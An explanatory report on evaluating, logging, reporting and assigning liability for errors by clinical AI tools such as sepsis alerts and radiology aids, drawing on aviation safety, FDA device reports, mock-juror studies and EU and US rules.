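If a hospital judges an alert by how many flagged patients deteriorate, the alert looks worse when staff respond well, because each patient they save counts as a false alarm. For example, if an alert flags 100 patients, 40 of them falsely, and staff save 30 of the other 60, then 70 patients turn out fine. On this measure, the hospital could not distinguish the alert from one that saves nobody and is false 70 times. Nurses see the same misleading outcomes and may also conclude that 70 alerts were false.

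Retraining the model on these patients can make it worse. In the new data, patients with these signs usually did well because staff treated them, so the model may assign such patients a lower risk and stop flagging them.

Judging alerts by the diagnosis instead of by deterioration doesn't solve the problem. Antibiotics can kill the bacteria in a patient's blood before the laboratory tests it, so a patient with sepsis may test negative. A doctor who has just read a sepsis alert may also be more likely to write "sepsis" in the notes, so a false alert can be counted as correct.

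Running the software before launch without showing staff its alerts prevents the alerts from affecting treatment. Staff will still treat some patients because of what they notice themselves, so this test measures the software's accuracy under ordinary care.

A hospital can learn more by showing the alert for a random half of flagged patients. Suppose 30% deteriorate with the alert and 50% without it, because nurses still catch some cases unaided. The alert then prevents 20 cases of deterioration per 100 flagged patients. The hospital most needs to know this effect, and can measure it without anyone deciding which alerts were "correct". Withholding warnings is acceptable only while there is real doubt that they help. Otherwise, a hospital can compare patients on either side of the alert threshold, as the Stanford researchers did.

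### Recording the advice and the response

A log of what the software recommended and what the clinician did is the nearest thing to a flight recorder for clinical AI. For the sepsis adviser, each entry should include the model's version, the data it used, the recommended dose, when it appeared and who saw it, the dose the patient received, and the doctor's reason for any difference.

The log must copy the data as they stood when the adviser made its recommendation. In the earlier example, the adviser recommended a second bag of fluid before the nurse had recorded the first. An investigator who opened the patient's record the next day would see the first bag listed at the time the nurse gave it, and might conclude that the adviser had failed to account for it.

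*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, which applies ideas from drug safety to AI, points out that automatic logs may leave out the clinical setting and are hard to interpret. A log might show that a doctor accepted a dose in four seconds but not that another patient was having a cardiac arrest. Drug safety reports include the patient's other treatments, the setting and what happened afterwards, and an AI report needs similar details. A typed reason from the doctor partly serves the purpose of a cockpit voice recorder. If doctors had to give one for every recommendation, they would soon fill the log with entries like "clinical judgement", so a hospital might ask only when they override a recommendation, and for a small random sample of those they accept.

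### Auditing patients the AI did not flag

A random audit can supply some of the missing outcomes. The hospital randomly selects patients the AI didn't flag, and experts review those patients' scans or records without seeing the AI's output.

The sample may have to be large. In the example with 9,500 unflagged patients, suppose experts review 300 and find no disease. The true rate of disease among unflagged patients could still be as high as about 1%, or 95 missed patients, so the AI might have caught anywhere from 51% to 100% of the cases. If experts reviewed 3,000 and found no disease, the lower bound would rise to about 91%. The hospital can review fewer patients by sampling more heavily from those who scored just below the threshold, where missed cases are more likely, and adjusting for this in the calculation.

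The review also needs a reliable way to determine whether each patient had the disease. A second radiologist can reread an old scan, but nobody would biopsy a random sample of women who appear healthy. For cancer, the hospital can check a registry for later diagnoses, which takes years but includes patients who moved to another hospital. For sepsis, experts can judge a case only from what staff wrote down.

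### Why agreement is a poor measure of safety

Ong and colleagues suggest tracking how often clinicians agree with the AI's advice, which is much easier to measure than how accurate the advice is. But a high agreement rate can mean either that the advice is good or that clinicians accept it uncritically.

Suppose two hospitals each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and doctors at both accept 950. Doctors at the first hospital reject all 50 wrong recommendations. Doctors at the second barely look and reject 50 almost at random, including only two or three of the wrong ones. Both hospitals report 95% agreement, but about 47 wrong recommendations go ahead at the second and none at the first.

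An expert review of 100 accepted recommendations from each hospital would probably distinguish the two, since it should find about five errors at the second hospital and none at the first. The sample should include cases where the AI confirmed the doctor's first impression, because AHRQ warns that clinicians may examine those outputs less closely.

Override rates are more useful for spotting change. If doctors override 15% of recommendations in March and 30% in April, the model, the data or the patients have probably changed. A slow fall is harder to interpret. Doctors may have learned that the tool is good or stopped checking it, or the vendor may have improved it. Rates from different tools are also hard to compare. Sivaraman and colleagues argue against expecting findings about an AI in one role, such as raising alerts, to hold for another, such as giving a second opinion.

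### Telling clinicians what happened

Clinicians can learn from collected outcomes only if somebody passes them on. A radiology department could send each radiologist a monthly list of cases in which they and the AI disagreed, with the later diagnosis beside each one. A ward doctor who overrides a sepsis alert could get a message two days later with the patient's outcome.

The list should include disagreements in which the radiologist was right and the AI was wrong, and some cases where the two agreed. If it contained only missed cancers, radiologists would learn to recall too many patients. They should also look at each scan again before they see the diagnosis, because a faint shadow looks obvious to anyone who knows it was cancer.

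Learning that a treated patient recovered doesn't show the doctor whether the alert was right. For slow diseases, old cases with known answers can give feedback the same day. The British eye-screening programme uses such cases to test its graders.

### AI events in the FDA's database

In the United States, manufacturers must report any death or serious injury that their medical devices may have caused, and any malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. The FDA collects these reports in a public database, MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. NASA's aviation safety reporting program received that many reports in less than three working days in 2023.

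Almost two-thirds of the reports concern a machine that identifies bacteria and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app, neither of which is much like a sepsis alert. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but in their own breakdown the four largest product categories account for only 82%.

Counts also depend on how researchers match devices to reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* gives 489 events (458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death) for 36 devices, about 5% of those it examined.

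Many reports lack basic facts. All 943 that Babic and colleagues examined omitted the location, and 32% omitted the date of the event, compared with 22% for medical devices in general. Two reports were classed as deaths, but the relatives who called the company either said the device was not involved or didn't suggest that it was. In a report classed as an injury, an analysis of a heart scan had wrongly found no problem, and the company blamed a human analyst. The database also doesn't record how often people use each device, so a product may have many reports simply because it is popular. Its manufacturer may also be unusually diligent about reporting.

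Even with better forms, many AI errors would go unreported because they are invisible in a single case. If a tool gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out not to have it, the tool may still be working properly, since one in five such patients should not have it. But if it gives 100 patients an 80% chance each and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, and no individual doctor would have a reason to report it. Babic and colleagues also describe a triage tool so unhelpful that doctors ignore it, but they don't report it because nothing has malfunctioned.

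*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives another sign of how much the reports miss. Of 903 AI devices, 43 had been recalled by August 2024. The researchers searched MAUDE and the safety notices on 18 European regulators' websites but found nothing about 22 of the 43.

Ren and colleagues also found that 12 of the 31 devices with reported problems in use had been recalled, compared with 31 of the other 872. This fits the idea that how people use an AI matters as much as the algorithm, but the evidence is weak because manufacturers publish European safety notices when they correct a product, so a notice and a recall may describe the same event.

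### Reports from hospitals, and new reporting schemes

MAUDE also excludes software that US law does not count as a device. Hospital incident reports could fill part of the gap, because staff can report any kind of problem. Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority, a state agency, searched the reports that hospitals send it and found very few that named AI as a cause, but did not publish a count (*Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, 2025). In most of the reports it examined, AI had detected a problem or been used to try to prevent one, for example by finding something on a scan that a person had missed. In one kind of harmful event, a new AI program for a monitoring device produced so many notifications that staff were slow to notice an urgent one.

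The agency does not take the low number as proof of safety. Staff may not know that a product uses AI, or may not mention it, and wrong advice that a clinician followed may be discovered only much later. The agency now asks staff to write "AI" in the report and name the software.

MedStar Health, an American hospital group, has added a way to flag AI-related incidents in its reporting system. Its safety researcher Raj Ratwani called this "a weak solution" in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, because staff may blame an AI problem on something else.

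In August 2026, the American safety organisation ECRI added a way to report AI errors and near misses to the confidential reporting service it has run since 1972. Its experts investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators about wider risks. The service is fairly close to NASA's system, with the useful addition of a reply.

ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision. These are shares of respondents, so they don't show how often AI is wrong. The main limit of copying NASA's system is that confidentiality only helps people who know about an error and are afraid to report it. The 35% who were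 unsure may include people who never noticed one.

Babic and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to report every three months on changes to a model's training data or the conditions of its use, and on how well it performs for different groups of patients. These reports could reveal errors that no single case would show, although they rely on companies to look for their own failures. Babic and colleagues also want independent investigators to establish whether the AI was involved in a death or serious injury before anyone files a report.

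Hospitals could make reporting easier by connecting the incident form to the AI log. When a nurse reported a late diagnosis, the form would automatically attach every AI score and recommendation for that patient from the previous week, even if the nurse did not suspect the software.

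## Who answers for a decision made with AI

When a doctor types a reason for overriding an AI tool, a patient's lawyer may later read it. How honestly clinicians record their reasons depends partly on whom patients, hospitals and courts blame when treatment goes wrong.

### The captain and the clinician

Under US aviation rules, the captain is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over its operation. Ong and colleagues' "digital copilot" would leave the clinician in a similar role.

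An airline captain flying on autopilot didn't choose the software and can't read its code, and neither did or can a doctor using an AI sepsis tool. But a regulator has certified the captain's aircraft, including its automation. The captain has trained for that aircraft type in a simulator, knows the published limits of its systems, and can report a mistake confidentially. After a serious accident, the NTSB examines the equipment, the training and the airline as well as the crew. It investigates to prevent future accidents. US law keeps its conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages, so families who sue need other evidence.

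A doctor may work with an AI tool that no regulator has reviewed, after an hour's training and with no clear limits on its use. If a patient is harmed, the hospital may investigate the software, but a malpractice claim usually starts with the question of whether the doctor was negligent.

Aviation investigators also blame individuals, as the NTSB did with the Portland captain. But the NTSB looked beyond him as well, and the industry changed its training as a result.

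### Just culture, and where its protection ends

Just culture is a policy that treats honest error as a matter for learning and reserves punishment for reckless or deliberate violations. Hospitals that use it often sort behaviour into three kinds. On the sepsis unit, they might look like this:

- **Honest error.** A doctor accepts a wrong dose because the screen doesn't show that the blood pressure reading is three hours old. The hospital fixes the screen.
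- **Risky habit.** A doctor has stopped checking doses, as have most colleagues, because the adviser is usually right and the shifts are busy. The hospital coaches the staff and looks at their workload.
- **Recklessness.** A doctor keeps approving doses without opening the patients' records, after a warning to stop. The hospital disciplines the doctor.

Managers often use a substitution test, in which they consider whether a comparable colleague in the same position would probably have done the same. For AI errors, a hospital could measure this by planting similar errors in training. If 40% of its doctors accept one, it would be unfair to single out the doctor whose patient was harmed.

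Even aviation limits the protection it gives pilots who report their own mistakes. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

A hospital's policy protects even less, because it binds only the hospital and not a licensing board, a prosecutor or the patient. In a negligence claim, the court asks whether the care fell below a reasonable standard, and care can fall below it because of an honest mistake. So a hospital can thank a doctor for reporting an error, and the patient can still sue over it. The patient may have good reason to, since an injury can require years of expensive care.

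Since 2005, US law has shielded reports that hospitals send to registered patient safety organisations, but not the ordinary medical record. If the doctor's reason for an override is in that record, the patient's lawyer can probably obtain it.

### Crumple zones and liability sinks

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the nearest human operator can similarly protect an automated system by absorbing the blame for a failure over which the operator had limited control.

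One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct gauge for the water and relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe but kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error in a headline.

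Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. She objects that the early coverage focused on them and mostly left out the designers, managers and regulators who had shaped their choices. Her cases show how this can happen, but they are a few well-known accidents, so they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the argument to AI. In its example, a medical chatbot recommends drugs the patient shouldn't take, and the nurse who now has to check the chatbot gets the blame for missing the error. The paper also quotes Elish on Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Her point is that nothing the autopilot did counted as a malfunction under its certification, so only the pilots could be said to have failed.

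This problem may be worse with clinical AI, because a single wrong answer may not count as a defect. The clinician who followed it then appears to be the only one who failed.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, make the legal version of the argument for England and Wales. A heat sink draws heat away from a machine, and they fear that clinicians will draw legal liability away from everyone else involved in an AI tool. (Lawton runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford and declared himself "a potential liability sink" as a competing interest.)

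They explain why an injured patient would usually sue over the clinician's conduct:

1. To win a negligence claim over a doctor's decision, the patient needs less evidence than for a claim against anyone further back in the chain.
2. A claim against the software company requires proof of a defect, which may take costly experts and access to an opaque system.
3. The product liability law dates from 1987. It appears not to cover software sold without hardware, and it judges a product as it was when supplied, so later updates don't count.
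4. An employer must pay for its employee's negligence, so the patient can expect to collect the money. But the court must first find that the employee was at fault.

A doctor who loses a lawsuit can ask the company that made the tool to contribute to the damages, but must show that the company is also liable, and the company's contract may exclude such claims. Lawton and colleagues mention a proposal for insurance schemes in which clinicians and developers pool the risk. They also suggest that, instead of recommending insulin, a tool could predict what would happen to a diabetic patient on each treatment. The doctor and patient would then choose between the treatments, so the doctor would still be liable but would have actually made the decision.

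The argument about who is easiest to sue is convincing, but it includes no count of actual claims. The law is also changing. A newer EU directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from December 2026, but it does not bind the United Kingdom.

In *Artificial intelligence in health care*, Ibrahim Habli, Tom Lawton and Zoe Porter consider moral rather than legal responsibility. Philosophers commonly say that people are responsible for an action if they controlled it and understood its likely consequences. A doctor controls whether to accept a recommendation but not how the software reached it, and may not be able to find out how it did. Habli, Lawton and Porter conclude that developers and safety engineers must share accountability with clinicians, although developers and engineers don't fully meet the two conditions either. All three also worked on the liability-sink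 paper, so neither paper independently supports the other.

They also say that AI adds little if doctors form their own opinion every time, and that doctors have even less control and understanding if they accept its advice blindly. This dilemma is too stark, because in the MASAI trial radiologists still read every mammogram and the AI helped by showing them where to look more closely.

### The case for a named decision-maker

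Patients have good reasons to want one person in charge. They need somebody who can answer questions and refuse bad advice. A doctor who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to make it carefully. If a doctor, a hospital and two software companies share responsibility equally, each may assume that another is checking.

Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, reject the argument that checking AI advice is just part of a clinician's existing job. A clinician in charge already collects advice from colleagues and computers and has to spot the errors in it, but a doctor can question a colleague's reasoning and often can't question the software's. Hospitals also buy such software because it is supposed to find things doctors can't, so a doctor who disagrees with it has no sure way to tell which of them is wrong.

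The doctor is also not always free to ignore the tool. Smith and colleagues imagine a case in which a national body approves it, a hospital pays for it, an insurer expects doctors to use it and a patient asks for it. They add that a regulator can strike off a dangerous doctor, whereas software companies face no comparable professional discipline. They want companies that set out to influence care to accept a duty of care to patients and share responsibility for foreseeable harm.

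They overstate how helpless doctors are. In the London simulation, doctors stopped 83% of the dangerous sepsis doses, and a doctor at the bedside can see that a patient is swollen with fluid that nobody has charted. A fairer approach would ask who was in the best position to prevent each error:

| What went wrong with the sepsis adviser | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| It recommended fluid for a visibly overloaded patient, and the doctor agreed without looking | The doctor |
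| It used an old blood pressure reading and didn't show the time | The developer |
| The doctor was covering two wards and had no time to check | The hospital |
| An update made its doses less safe, and nobody tested the new version | The developer and the hospital |

Sharing responsibility this way can still leave a named decision-maker in place, just as airlines keep their captains although the NTSB also investigates manufacturers. It also shouldn't make compensation harder to get, as it would if patients had to prove a software defect before anyone paid. Patients could instead claim against the hospital, which could then recover a share from the developer unless it had signed a contract that rules this out.

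### What mock jurors decided

American researchers tested how potential jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with an AI. In their study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan that the AI had correctly flagged as abnormal. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused permanent injury (AJMC, 2026).

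Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study that randomly assigned participants to one of two scenarios. In the first, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the second, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of participants given the first scenario found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care, compared with 53% of those given the second.

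If the groups were about equal in size, the true gap could plausibly be from 11 to 33 percentage points. Penn State says jurors were almost 50% more likely to side against the radiologist who read once, but the percentages it reports work out to about 40%. Slightly more than half of jurors still found against the radiologist who read twice.

If 12 people like these formed a jury, at least seven would initially side against the radiologist about 95% of the time after one reading, but only 47% of the time after two. If the initial majority usually prevailed, the second reading would affect verdicts more than the individual answers suggest, though discussion and expert witnesses could also change jurors' minds.

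The study didn't investigate the reasons for the gap. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports a suggestion that a single reading looks like passive deference to the machine. This explanation is odd because the radiologist overruled the machine in both versions. Participants may have thought that someone who looked twice had taken more care.

The same research group had published an earlier experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality and answered one yes-or-no question about the duty of care. Participants judged the radiologist more harshly if an AI had found the abnormality, and less harshly if the AI had missed it too. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, said in Brown University's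 *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that radiologists who miss an abnormality that AI found could be worse off than if they had missed it without AI.

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants judged the radiologist less harshly when they were told the AI's error rates. That makes sense, because dismissing a warning looks much less careless if most such warnings are false. Hospitals therefore have a legal as well as a clinical reason to measure how often their AI is wrong.

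Together, the results give radiologists a reason to agree with the AI. Suppose it flags 100 scans, of which 30 show a bleed. A radiologist using independent judgement correctly dismisses 65 of the 70 false flags but also dismisses two of the 30 bleeds. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit and accepts every flag will find those two bleeds but will also send 65 more patients without a bleed for further tests. That may be worthwhile for bleeding in the brain but probably isn't for a minor abnormality. Agreeing is also safer for the radiologist when the AI flags nothing, but in those cases it could lead to missed disease.

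An older experiment also suggests that following the AI is legally safe. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that Tobia and colleagues found potential jurors "surprisingly favorable" to doctors' use of AI. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* feared that a patient could sue them for failing to act on a risk score, or for acting too slowly. One worried about being off sick when a score came in. A good alert protocol sends alerts to one named person, so it should also name a substitute for when that person is away.

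Radiologists could protect themselves by reading more scans twice. Bernstein told AJMC that this would increase reading time but reduce liability when the radiologist misses something. The extra time might be modest if radiologists took a second look only when they disagreed with the AI. A radiologist who reads 60 scans a day, disagrees with the AI on six and spends three minutes on each second look would need 18 more minutes. But some AI tools move urgent scans to the front of the queue, and a radiologist who opens a scan because the AI flagged it knows about the flag before the first reading. Radiologists might also record a hurried first reading only for legal protection, much as Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect checklist use.

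Hypothetical cases are limited evidence about real trials. Participants read a short summary and heard no lawyers, expert witnesses or fellow jurors. They judged only whether the radiologist met the duty of care, but a real patient must also prove that the breach caused the injury. The researchers used an invented case because most real claims settle privately or take years, which also means that few radiologists will face a jury. In England, judges decide such claims without a jury. No radiologist took part, so the experiments show an incentive to defer to AI but not how many radiologists act on it.

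### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that makes a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger patients, it must suspend the system and tell the supplier and the regulator. Article 26 doesn't mention time, although a regulator could reasonably read "support" to include it.

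Hospitals must also keep the system's automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months. Six months would be too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may not appear until two years later.

None of these duties applies to AI medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Lawmakers had agreed in May 2026 to keep these devices under the high-risk rules, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Tools already in use by the 2028 date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by August 2030.

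The same regulation weakened a duty that already applies. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

The US FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026. The guidance covers the exemption for products whose recommendations clinicians can review for themselves, without relying mainly on the software. The FDA has treated urgent decisions as a poor fit for this exemption because a doctor in a hurry can't do such a review. The agency therefore recognises that oversight takes time, but it regulates products and can't make a hospital provide that time.

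The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, published voluntary guidance on using AI in September 2025. Its seven elements are governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. None of them specifically addresses whether clinicians have the authority or time to overrule a tool.

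The English guidance that Lawton and colleagues describe comes closest to merely naming a responsible person. It requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision and warns that this person may be legally accountable for it.

| Rule | Competence | Authority to override | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The design must help users understand the system | The design must allow it | Not mentioned |
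| AI Act, Article 26 | Required | Required | Not mentioned, unless "support" includes it |
| FDA guidance | Assumes a qualified clinician | The clinician must not have to rely mainly on the software | Affects whether a product is exempt, but hospitals need not provide it |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Recommends training | Not a separate element | Not a separate element |
| English guidance | Requires a healthcare professional | Gives that person the final decision | Not part of the rule Lawton's group describes |

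A hospital can work out the missing requirement itself. In a 12-bed unit, a sepsis adviser that makes one recommendation per patient every hour would produce 288 a day. At two minutes each, checking them all would take 9.6 hours of doctors' time. If the hospital can't staff those hours, it should have the adviser make fewer recommendations or state in writing which ones doctors don't need to check. Otherwise, a doctor may have to answer in court for not making a check that nobody had time to make.
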